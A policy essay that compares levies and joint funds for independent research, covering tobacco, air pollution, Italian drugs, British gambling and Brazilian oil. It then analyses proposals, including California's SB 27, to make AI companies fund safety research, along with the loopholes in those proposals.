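Industry sponsorship does not always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal experiments on cholesterol drugs reported larger benefits than industry ones. A likely reason is that a company uses animal results to decide whether to pay for human trials, so inflated results would lose it money. Still, 18 of 19 industry studies drew conclusions in favor of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

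Registration rules make it hard for a company to hide a trial that goes badly, because the company must list the trial publicly before it starts. The 2007 law expanded this duty in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets a fine of up to $10,000 for breaking the registry rules, and up to another $10,000 a day if the company does not correct the violation within 30 days of a notice. One FDA compliance report lists 42 preliminary notices for possible violations.

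A protocol written in advance prevents a company from changing what it measures after seeing the data, but it can commit the company to an unfair comparison. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-funded trials. The results favored the sponsor in 90 percent of those that made the full protocol available and in 84 percent of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A protocol gives better protection when a regulator can object to it before the study begins, as the FDA can with the safety studies it requires.

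Hiring an outside laboratory helps little if the company chooses and pays it. In the 1970s, US investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had falsified safety data on its clients' products. A jury convicted three of its former officials in 1983. Regulators responded with record-keeping standards and inspections, which make fraud harder but leave laboratories dependent on their customers. Pooled research funds can remove that dependence by letting someone other than the company choose the researchers.

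Access to the raw data lets other people check a company's interpretation, where Cochrane found one of the clearest differences. The FDA receives individual patient data when a company applies for approval and can redo the analysis, but independent researchers seldom can. Only five of the 409 widely cited trials simply made their data available to others. According to the GAO, about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained information that the company claimed as confidential. The EPA had the resources to challenge only about 14 claims a year, concentrating on health and safety studies, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged.

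## Levies and joint funds that pay for independent research

A company that pays for a study usually also decides what to study, who does the work and when to stop paying. Under a levy or a joint fund, other people can make some of those decisions. The number they make varies widely, and the American tobacco industry kept most of the decisions while appearing to give them up.

### The tobacco industry's research council

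In January 1954, soon after experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, American tobacco companies published a joint statement in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into smoking, though no law required them to. The body they founded, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, spent roughly $300 million over four decades.

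The council had some features of an independent funder. A board of academic scientists reviewed many of the applications, and the researchers worked at universities and published their results. But much of the money went to research on the general biology of cancer and other diseases, which produced respectable papers but did not test whether cigarettes caused those diseases. Industry lawyers also chose a separate group of "special projects", partly to find evidence and witnesses for lawsuits. The companies cited the council's research as proof that scientists had not yet settled whether smoking caused disease.

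In 1998 the council closed under a legal settlement between the companies and most of the states. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had used it as part of a long-running fraud. The companies benefited from the choice of research questions, so few of the scientists needed to falsify anything. A reviewer who checked the quality of each study separately would probably have missed the problem.

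### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s the EPA and vehicle makers kept arguing over the science of exhaust fumes. The agency's head and the companies' chief executives agreed to pay for research jointly, and in 1980 they founded the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston. The law does not require carmakers to contribute, but they needed evidence that the EPA would believe, because the Clean Air Act forbids emission controls that themselves create an unreasonable risk to health.

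The EPA and industry each pay half of the Health Effects Institute's core budget, according to Heierbacher (2010). The EPA awarded the institute $25 million in 2011 (Pollution Online, 2011). If that money covered one of the institute's five-year plans, the core budget was about $10 million a year.

The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the Health Effects Institute's board, but the sponsors have very little say after that. According to a presentation by the institute, the board appoints two committees without asking the sponsors. A research committee chooses all the studies by competition and oversees them. A review committee that had no part in choosing the studies examines the results and writes a commentary. The institute publishes every result, favorable or not, with the commentary.

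This prevents a committee from judging the success of its own choices and a sponsor from hiding a bad result. The Health Effects Institute acknowledges that sponsors still contribute ideas to the five-year plan, so they could influence the choice of topics a little, but carmakers and their regulator seldom want to influence it in the same direction.

The institute was slow to complete research. When the GAO audited it in 1986, six years after its founding, it had completed four of 49 projects, which had an estimated total cost of $15 million (GAO's *Air Quality Standards*). By 2011 it had funded more than 250 studies.

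### Two disputed studies of air pollution

The institute did its best-known work on two studies it had not funded. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on about 8,000 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Two years later, a study of about 550,000 adults, using American Cancer Society data, found that the death rate was 17 percent higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

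The EPA relied heavily on both studies in 1997, when it set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups, which faced large bills for cleaner equipment, said nobody outside the research teams had checked the data. The Harvard team did not want to publish the records because it had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society therefore asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis.

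HEI chose a team under Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa who had worked on neither study. The team first checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates and repeated the calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and considered explanations that the first researchers had not, such as local income, climate and access to health care.

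In 2000 the team reported a difference of 28 percent for the six cities and 18 percent for the larger study, almost the same as the original figures. Its new findings included a stronger link between pollution and death among people with less education, and a link between deaths and another pollutant, sulfur dioxide. Including sulfur dioxide in the analysis weakened the link with fine particles.

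After the reanalysis, opponents of the limits could no longer plausibly argue that the two studies had got their arithmetic wrong, though they still disputed what caused the pattern. The demand for public data returned in 2018, when the EPA itself proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data were not public. The Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) describes the institute's research as having had a "prominent and critical role" in American air quality standards. That is the institute's own assessment, but the reanalysis supports it, because half of the institute's money came from an industry with reason to welcome the opposite result.

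### Italy's charge on drug promotion

A 2003 Italian law required drug companies to pay 5 percent of their yearly promotional spending, excluding staff expenses. A 2021 law on rare diseases helped raise the charge to 7 percent, according to the Italian Medicines Agency's notice *Self-certification and 7% contribution*. Companies report their own spending, and the staff exclusion leaves out the cost of sales representatives, who are often a large part of drug marketing.

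The charge raised roughly €40 million a year at first. Research receives only part of this, because the law reserves half for drugs for rare diseases and divides the rest among several uses. The agency invites proposals from researchers at noncommercial institutions and selects among them with help from outside reviewers. AIFA's *Independent clinical research* lists comparisons between existing medicines among the program's aims. Companies have little reason to pay for these comparisons, since their own drug might prove inferior.

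One example is ShortHER, a trial of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab in about 1,250 women. Doctors normally give the drug for a year, and the trial tested whether nine weeks would work as well. A positive result could only have reduced the manufacturer's sales. In 2018 the researchers reported that they could not show that the shorter course was as good. After five years, 85 percent of the women on it were alive and free of cancer, compared with 88 percent of those treated for a year. Heart problems were about a third as common with the shorter course, a useful finding for treating patients who already have weak hearts.

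The agency received 454 proposals in one year, according to Fedaiisf, a federation of Italian drug representatives, and it funded about 50 studies in each of its first rounds. It invited proposals every year from 2005 to 2009, but only twice in the next seven years, in 2012 and 2016. Companies owed the charge throughout, but this guaranteed only the income, not the research, so a hospital that had hired staff for trials could not count on another grant.

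With the program in place, companies still run most drug research in Italy. In 2023, they sponsored 505 of the 611 trials the country approved, and hospitals, universities and other noncommercial bodies sponsored the other 106 (AIFA). These figures don't show how many of the 106 would have happened without the charge.

### Why Britain gave up on voluntary gambling contributions

Britain offers the closest comparison between voluntary and compulsory schemes because it has tried both in the gambling industry. Until 2025, gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention or treatment as a condition of their license, but their regulator, the Gambling Commission, could not set the amount. Most of the money went to the charity GambleAware, which decided how to spend it.

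GambleAware's target was £10 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the industry's gross gambling yield, the amount customers stake minus what they win back. It received £9.6 million in the year to March 2019. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling, which advises the regulator, described the problems with this arrangement in *Advice to the Gambling Commission on a statutory levy* (2020). Only 64 percent of licensed operators contributed in 2018–19. The following year, ten companies gave 63 percent of the money, the median donation was £250, and some companies gave £10.

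The many small donations are weaker evidence of free-riding than the board took them to be. The government later calculated that about 80 percent of license holders have a yearly yield of less than £100,000. At the target rate of 0.1 percent, such a business owed less than £100, so one that gave £250 gave more than its share. The 36 percent of operators that gave nothing are better evidence of free-riding.

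The companies' control over the money was a more serious problem. The five largest had promised £100 million to a committee under Lord Chadlington, but in June 2020 their trade association announced that GambleAware would get it instead. This showed that the companies could redirect a sum ten times GambleAware's yearly target. A charity that depends on such donors may avoid offending them even if no one asks it to.

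A House of Lords committee that investigated gambling in 2020 wanted a compulsory levy for this reason. In a later debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Harm* (2022), one speaker said a levy would separate giving the money from deciding how to use it. The speaker also pointed out that bookmakers already paid about £80 million a year under a compulsory levy that supports horse racing, while voluntary payments for gambling harm came to £20 million or less.

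### How the levy works

The levy began in April 2025 under a power that had been in the Gambling Act since 2005 and that no government had used. It applies to everyone with an operating license from the Gambling Commission, except those who would owe £10 or less. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) sets these main rates:

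| Business | Share of the previous year's gross gambling yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bookmakers at racecourses, bingo halls, arcades for adults | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting, makers of gambling machines | 0.1% |

Under Britain's gambling levy, online companies pay the most because some of their products have higher rates of problem gambling and because casinos and shops have higher running costs. New Zealand links its levy more directly to harm, basing each sector's rate partly on how many people seek help because of that sector's gambling. British officials thought they did not yet have good enough evidence on harm to calculate what the industry owed for it.

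The government first proposed to exempt businesses with a yield under £500,000, but dropped the idea because it would have exempted most license holders. Including them made the levy fairer but raised little extra money. About 83 percent of the first year's money came from online license holders, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025).

The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year (Murray, 2025). Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, awards most of the research money. The Gambling Commission spends a smaller part on questions relevant to its regulatory work, with a budget of £2.8 million for 2026–27 (Gambling Commission).

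| | Voluntary scheme | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | 64% of operators in 2018–19 | All license holders that owe more than £10 |
| Who set the amount | Each company | Ministers and Parliament |
| Yearly total | £9.6 million in 2018–19, about £47 million in 2022–23 | Just under £120 million in 2025–26 |
| Spent on research | About £9 million in 2022–23 | £22.1 million in 2025–26 |
| Who chose the research | GambleAware | UKRI and the Gambling Commission |

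About £12 million of the £22.1 million research budget, a little more than half, is new to the field if the levy replaced all the money that GambleAware and the public research councils had been spending. GambleAware had spent about £9 million a year on research, and the councils had spent about £3 million on gambling since 2019, or less than £1 million a year. The estimate does not account for inflation or for research that companies had funded through settlements with the regulator.

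It also assumes that voluntary payments would have stayed at their 2022–23 level, but they had grown almost fivefold in four years. The four largest operators had publicly committed to paying 1 percent while politicians were calling for a levy, so the growth may owe as much to the threat of compulsion as to goodwill. The levy's rate of 1.1 percent on online gambling was a small increase for these companies, and it also applied to rivals that had been giving almost nothing.

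### The first year of levy research

By 2026 UKRI had funded 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 partnerships between universities and other organizations, four researchers to work with government and the regulator, and a national research center led by Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow (UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*). This work had not yet had time to change any rules or treatments. UKRI expects to spend £20 million to £25 million a year for five years.

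Public control of the program did not prevent a dispute over industry influence at its start. UKRI's first advertisement for the center required applicants to form partnerships outside universities and listed industry as one kind of partner. Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling advertising, said that the research themes "could have been written by the gambling industry". He complained that the industry likes studies of why certain individuals become addicted and dislikes studies of its products and advertising. UKRI revised the advertisement seven times, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025). UKRI said that working with gambling companies was never compulsory and that it would allow this only where the research required it.

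Prochaska's complaint resembles what happened with tobacco, where the choice of topics was enough to protect the companies. The projects UKRI later funded partly address it. UKRI lists reviews of sleep, menstrual change and neurodivergence, which concern causes within the gambler, but also reviews of marketing restrictions, sports sponsorship and the commercial causes of harm. The center describes itself as free from industry involvement.

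Researchers' past funding is harder to deal with. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, told Times Higher Education that it is generally wise for fields in this position to make people who took industry money wait five years before they apply. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that almost every gambling researcher in the country has received money from GambleAware, so a ban would leave hardly anyone to do the work. He hopes public funding will attract good scientists who had stayed away for fear of damaging their reputations. If he is right, the problem will slowly shrink as new people enter the field.

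The change also disrupted existing services. GambleAware closed at the end of March 2026. Its chief executive warned members of Parliament that nobody was in charge of the new system as a whole and that some important datasets might be lost (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026)). That system had replaced her own charity, but the government also saw a gap and offered charities three months of transition grants (SBC News' *Government clears the air for gambling charities with transition grants* (2026)). A government that replaces a voluntary fund should probably keep it running alongside the new system for a year.

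### Brazil's 1 percent clause

Brazil also requires its oil industry to pay for research, but lets the companies choose much of the research. In the late 1990s, when the country opened the industry to competition, officials worried that the state-controlled company Petrobras would behave more like a private firm and stop investing in research (IBP's *Booklet for Best Practices for oil and gas companies and technology partners* (2022)). The new oil regulator, ANP, therefore put a research clause into the contracts for exploring and producing oil.

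The clause requires a company to spend 1 percent of a large field's gross revenue on research, development and innovation. Under the usual type of contract, it applies only to fields productive enough to owe the government an extra payment called the special participation. In the older contracts, at least half of the money must go to universities and other institutions accredited by ANP, according to Mayer Brown's *Brazil Energy Journal* (2022). Under those contracts, a field with revenue of $5 billion produces $50 million for research, and the company may spend up to $25 million of it without an accredited institution. Across the industry, the clause has recently generated several billion reais a year, most of it from Petrobras.

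The clause sets a minimum amount the company must spend, rather than a levy. ANP decides what kinds of spending qualify, and the company picks the projects and partners. The clause is meant to develop Brazilian technology and reserves no money for research on the harm that oil does.

Mancini and Paz Antolín (2018), in *Oil sector and technological development*, interviewed 73 people who knew the industry well and surveyed 156 coordinators of research projects. They concluded that the clause had strengthened Petrobras's contribution to technology, brought in new participants and increased scientific research. It had done little for relations between oil companies and their suppliers, and small technology companies had played only a minor part.

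These findings suggest that the clause added research, but they cannot show how much. People whose projects depend on the clause have good reason to praise it, and nobody can observe what Petrobras would have spent without it. The company had run a large research center since the 1960s and needed new technology to reach oil in very deep water, so it would surely have paid for some of this research anyway. The money for accredited institutions is more likely to be new spending than the money the company could spend on itself, because a company rarely gives universities so much by choice.

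### Does control matter more than the source of the money?

Defenders of industry funding often argue that it does no harm if the companies cannot influence the research. The tobacco council and HEI are imperfect evidence for this. Industry money funded both, and only the tobacco council misled the public, but half of HEI's core money comes from the government, so the two bodies differ in their source of funds as well as in who controls them.

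| Scheme | Who pays | Who picks the studies | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research council | Tobacco companies, by choice | A scientific board, and lawyers for some projects | The companies |
| Health Effects Institute | Vehicle makers and the EPA, by choice | A committee that the sponsors do not appoint | Either sponsor |
| GambleAware | Gambling companies, in amounts they chose | The charity | Any large donor, in effect |
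| British gambling levy | Gambling companies, by law | UKRI and the Gambling Commission | Ministers and Parliament |
| Italian drug fund | Drug companies, by law | The medicines agency | Parliament, or the agency if it invites no proposals |
| Brazilian research clause | Oil companies, by contract | The companies, within the regulator's rules | No company on its own |

Italy's program is a better test of whether control of research matters more than the source of its funding, because companies provide all the money but choose none of the research. The Italian agency used this money to fund a trial that could have cut the sales of a profitable drug. Companies also funded the industry-sponsored trials in Cochrane's review, but the sponsor usually controlled the study, and the results tended to favor its product. This supports the idea that control matters more, though the Italian example is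 only one trial, and nobody seems to have compared the program's results with those of other trials as Cochrane did.

GambleAware was a charity with its own trustees and chose its own projects, but its donors could redirect or withhold their money, and that alone was enough to make people distrust its research. A funder that chooses its own studies still has little independence if it could lose its income by choosing ones its donors dislike. Making payments compulsory takes this power away from companies. As the Italian gaps show, it can leave the government with a similar power, which matters most when a government wants the industry to grow.

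HEI seems to be an exception, since it has lasted for more than 45 years on voluntary contributions. Its two sponsors, the EPA and the carmakers, were on opposite sides of the same argument, and each needed findings that the other would accept. The carmakers also knew that the EPA would set limits even without good evidence. The tobacco companies faced no such regulator in 1954, and they profited from every year of doubt. A voluntary joint fund is therefore most likely to work when a regulator is about to act and both sides would lose more from bad evidence than from unwelcome findings.

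Even a fund with secure money and full control over its choices may depend on the industry for data. The Krewski team could check the air pollution studies because Harvard and the American Cancer Society gave it their records. Gambling companies hold detailed records of what each online customer bets, loses and tries next, which researchers cannot collect on their own. The Lords committee wanted operators to give researchers their data, as Sharman notes in a summary of its report. Under the government's plan for the levy, UKRI would only encourage companies to share it.

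## Proposals to make AI companies fund safety research

Britain makes gambling companies pay for research on gambling harm, but no government seems to have placed a similar duty on AI companies. In 2023, researchers suggested a figure for safety spending, and in December 2026 a California senator introduced a bill that would let state officials set one.

### One third of the research budget

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 co-authors published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Among other things, they wanted more work on making models honest, understanding how models work inside and testing them for dangerous abilities.

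They asked companies to allocate this money voluntarily, but they wanted the law to hold developers of the most advanced models liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Liability would encourage some safety research, because fixing a known flaw is often cheaper than paying damages. But it is a poor way to fund research into dangers nobody has noticed yet. It could even discourage a company from looking for them, since a danger becomes foreseeable once the company's own researchers have described it. American chemical companies had a similar reason not to test their products.

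Bengio and his co-authors described the one-third share as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, although a company that spent exactly one third on safety would have twice as much left for everything else. They did not derive the share from an estimate of how much research the field needed. It is far above anything companies have disclosed. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, which is less than a fifth of the proposed share. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the proposal refers to money rather than compute, and its "ethical use" category could include work on bias or privacy that Anthropic may not have counted.

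### A 25 percent tax credit

A 2025 proposal would give companies a 25 percent tax credit for safety research. Suppose a hypothetical company has a research budget of $12 billion and spends $600 million of it on real safety research. If the credit led the company to do a third more of this research, the total would rise to $800 million, or about 7 percent of the budget. The credit would cost taxpayers $200 million, a quarter of the total, and produce $200 million of new research. Taxpayers would get less for their money if the company also relabeled other work as safety research.

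The United States already gives companies a general research credit of up to 20 percent on spending above a base amount, and safety research can qualify. How much incentive a separate safety research credit would add therefore depends on whether a company could claim both for the same work. A credit is easier to pass than a mandate because companies have little reason to oppose it, but it seems very unlikely to bring the share any company spends on safety research near one third.

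### What SB 27 would require

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, comes closer to a spending floor. Its sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the bill's terms in detail. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they also list many ways companies could get around it.

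The main duties apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

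Two limits would apply from April 1, 2027. A company could use only a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, which includes training models, running experiments and running AI agents that do research. It would also have to wait after the last change to a new model's weights before using that model to automate such research. During the wait, it could still train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. This is a compulsory version of the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, would review both limits every quarter.

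From July 2027, SB 27 would allow but not require the emergency office to set a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation. The bill itself would not require a company to spend anything more on safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. These conditions would protect companies from an arbitrary minimum, but would also give them grounds to contest a sensible one. Governments can also leave such powers unused for a long time, as Britain did for two decades with its power to impose a gambling levy.

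The bill would also make each company publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on what its models can do, how much its employees think AI speeds up their work, and how it divides its compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Lifland and colleagues, who look mainly at how far the bill would slow AI down, think the reports account for a small minority of its effect, apart from helping officials check compliance. The reports could still matter a good deal for safety funding, even if the office never sets a minimum, because outsiders could use them to compare companies, as they did with chemical plants' emissions.

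| Provision | Starts | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute for frontier research and development | April 1, 2027 | The percentage |
| Wait before a new model can automate that research | April 1, 2027 | The length |
| Power to set a minimum of compute for safety | July 2027 | Whether the office uses it, and the share |
| Independent verification of the monthly reports | October 1, 2028 | How much it will cost |

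Companies would therefore report their own figures, without a required independent check, for 15 months after the office gained the power to set a safety minimum. Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to audit during that period.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, either by asking a court to order a company to comply or by seeking a fine for each day of a violation. The maximum daily fine would be $1 million or a percentage of the company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill does not yet give the percentage. Whether a safety minimum works could depend on that percentage. In the invented example of a one-third floor, the company had to fund $2.4 billion of new research a year, or about $6.6 million a day. If the fine for a single violation were $1 million a day, the company would save money by ignoring the rule until a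 court ordered it to comply. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, a rate of 0.02 percent would raise the fine to $8 million a day and remove the saving.

### Whether the bill can pass in time

SB 27 is still a proposal. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. Both houses would have to pass the bill, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign it.

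Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California laws usually take effect the following January. An earlier start generally requires an urgency clause, which needs two thirds of the votes. The bill's April date therefore depends on reaching that threshold as well as on unusual speed. Lifland and colleagues have particular reason to worry about a delay, because their median forecasts for the arrival of an AI that outperforms human AI researchers all fall in 2027, the earliest in May. If they are right, a law that took effect in January 2028 would probably come too late for its main purpose.

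A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, but if Congress adopted it as written, it could conflict with some of the California proposals.

Supporters say waiting is more dangerous than passing a flawed law. Becker argues that competition is "fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside him, said companies know of basic safety practices but mostly don't follow them because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the best argument for a rule that also binds a company's rivals. Mowshowitz would have rejected a bill like SB 27 a year earlier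 for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks AI may soon be able to improve itself with little human help.

### Federal bills and AI taxes

Three federal proposals, none of which is law, would regulate the most advanced AI models, but none seems to require companies to fund safety research. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*,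 report that Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she revised in November, would set a federal minimum for AI legislation and add self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk.

These bills would still indirectly make companies spend money on safety, because a company that needs approval to release a model will pay for whatever tests the regulator requires. But like other testing requirements, this would produce little general knowledge. A regulator could approve every model on the market without anyone knowing how to control a much more capable one.

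The best-known proposals to tax AI aim to share the gains or help people who lose their jobs, not to fund safety research. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for worker retraining and infrastructure. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a "robot tax" to benefit workers harmed by automation. Amodei suggested that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from AI models go to the government for redistribution. Jones, however, suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. A tax on AI adds nothing to safety research unless the law reserves some of the money for it, and displaced workers are a much larger group of voters than safety researchers.

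Even a small reserved share would fund a lot of safety research, however. If AI models earned $100 billion a year, a 3 percent tax would raise $3 billion. Reserving a tenth of that would give safety research $300 million a year and leave 90 percent for everyone else.

### One relabelled project, two rules satisfied

SB 27 would give companies a stronger incentive to relabel their work than an ordinary spending floor does. Suppose a company uses 45 percent of its compute for research and development, 5 percent for risk mitigation and 50 percent for customers. The state caps research and development at 40 percent and requires at least 10 percent for risk mitigation. The company could comply with both rules without changing its work, by reporting five percentage points of research and development as risk mitigation. For example, it might reclassify the training that makes its chatbot follow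 instructions more reliably.

Monthly reports make false classification easier to spot. If reported risk mitigation doubled in the month the minimum took effect, a regulator would know to investigate, as economists did when Chinese companies' research spending clustered at the tax threshold. Employees could also report a false classification. AB 1, a companion bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen protection for AI whistleblowers and assign independent evaluators to large developers. The evaluators could see what a project was for, which a table of compute shares can't show. But SB 27 could pass without AB 1.

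Companies could also raise the research share they report through their choice of counting method or chips. SB 27 measures compute in arithmetic operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company owns 100 old chips and 100 new ones, and counts each new chip as two old ones because it performs twice as many operations. Some research may not benefit from the extra operations, for instance because it is limited by how fast the chips can move data. If the company uses half of its chips for such research, it would report a research share of 33 percent with the old chips and 67 percent with the new ones.

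The same method can overstate safety work. Ten chips used for safety research make up 3.3 percent of the company's compute if they are old and 6.7 percent if they are new. Lifland and colleagues also call the measure unfair, because a company with a wider mix of chips can manipulate the figures more. The legislature could fix much of this by requiring all companies to use one method, such as weighting each chip by its rental price.

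### A share of what?

Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes AB 1 and supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about capping research compute as a fraction of total compute. Even if companies measure the fraction honestly, such a cap lets those with bigger customer businesses do more of the research that the bill treats as dangerous. Under a 40 percent cap, a company that uses 60 units of compute for everything else may use 40 for research, while one that uses 15 for everything else may use only 10. A company could also raise its limit by giving away cheap services that use a lot of compute.

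This complicates the argument over regulatory capture, the charge that large companies use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. Mowshowitz expects this charge and answers that the bills' meaningful restrictions fall only on the frontier laboratories, putting them at a disadvantage. His answer works for a small startup, which the bill doesn't cover, but less well for a new laboratory that spends more than $1 billion on research though it has few customers, since the cap would restrict it most.

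A safety minimum based on total compute has the opposite bias, because it would require more safety work from a company with many customers than from a secretive laboratory that does the same research and sells nothing. Basing the minimum on research compute would tie it more closely to the danger, but it would also give companies another reason to classify research as something else.

### Smaller models and other firms

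The cap and the wait apply only to models above 10^25 operations, which Lifland and colleagues consider the bill's most serious loophole. Developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model of 10^25 operations could match one of 9 × 10^25 operations from two years earlier. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that a company could still use during a wait of several months. The company could do its AI research with the smaller model and avoid the wait.

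The threshold also affects who is covered because, as Lifland and colleagues read the bill, only research spending on models above 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion. A company that moved enough of its research to smaller models might therefore escape the cap, and possibly a safety minimum too. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. But removing it entirely would extend the rules to many small experiments that pose no particular danger, all of which would have to be recorded.

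Research could also move to other firms. A startup that rents a leading company's model could use it for AI research without any wait, and the compute would not count toward the leading company's cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the leading company would end up with the results. This could happen through a sale or a partnership. If the safety minimum were a share of total compute, moving research to other firms would also lower the minimum. A company with 100 units of compute and a 10 percent minimum must use 10 units for safety work, but if it moves 20 units of research to a partner, it must use only 8.

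A law could count the compute that a company pays for or controls elsewhere. That would catch a partner set up for the purpose but not an independent startup. To stop the startup, the law would have to make AI companies monitor how customers use their models, which many customers would dislike.

### Letting officials define safety

Someone has to decide what counts as "risk mitigation", and a public official may have their own motives. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal government's voluntary AI risk framework, and another administration might restore them. If funding depended on such a list of risks, companies could find that research they had funded for years no longer counted, and researchers would have an incentive to study whatever worried the current government.

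The usual alternative is to let companies decide what counts as safety research, but they have a stronger financial interest in a loose definition than any official does. A narrower definition would reduce the problem whether officials or companies apply it. For example, a legislature could count only work on preventing mass casualties and keeping AI systems under human control, and leave bias and privacy to other laws. This would exclude much of the work covered by "ethical use" in the 2023 proposal, but people with very different politics could agree on most of what remained.

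California's definitions could also spread. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53, its existing AI transparency law, has consequences for the rest of the United States and the world.

### Rivals who are not bound

SB 27 could not bind a foreign laboratory that does no business in California. Critics of limits on AI often argue that such rules would give China the lead. Becker replies that nobody wins the race by creating "a system we can neither understand nor control". This is a good reason for a company to slow down if its own next model would be uncontrollable, but it doesn't cover the case where a foreign rival builds the same system a few months later.

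Lifland and colleagues hope the bill could provide an extra year or so, though they call that estimate "quite optimistic". They would use the time for safety research and for seeking a longer slowdown through federal and international agreements. If those negotiations failed, any rival not bound by the bill and less than a year behind could have caught up.

This objection is much stronger against the cap than against a safety minimum, which a company could meet by using less compute for customers instead of slowing its capability research. Real companies need customers' money to buy more chips, so the minimum would still delay that research somewhat, but probably only modestly. A legislature that was mainly worried about foreign competition could therefore drop the cap and keep the minimum, although in Gan's model a minimum alone leaves the risk high.

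Published safety research also reaches foreign rivals. If an accident at a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans, they are better off when that laboratory uses good safety methods, even though a company may see publishing its research as help for its competitors.

### A floor or an independent fund

SB 27 would let companies choose their own safety projects, so they could avoid awkward questions, as the tobacco industry did. An independent fund could, for example, pay for work showing that a profitable training method is unsafe.

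If five companies each spent $12 billion a year on research, a 1 percent levy on that spending would raise $600 million a year, about three times what Canada and Germany have recently committed to Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. In California, however, a levy would probably count as a tax and need a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature.

A grant would not give outside researchers access to unreleased models, where some dangers may appear first. A company's own safety team can run an experiment on such a model the same day. Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, since each additional person with access to a model's weights makes theft a little easier.

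In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for public investment in the expertise, secure facilities and institutions that this requires. Secure government facilities would give independent researchers better access to models, because they could work there without needing their own copies. But if general taxes paid for these facilities, the public would be paying to address dangers that a few companies create, whereas a levy could make those companies pay.

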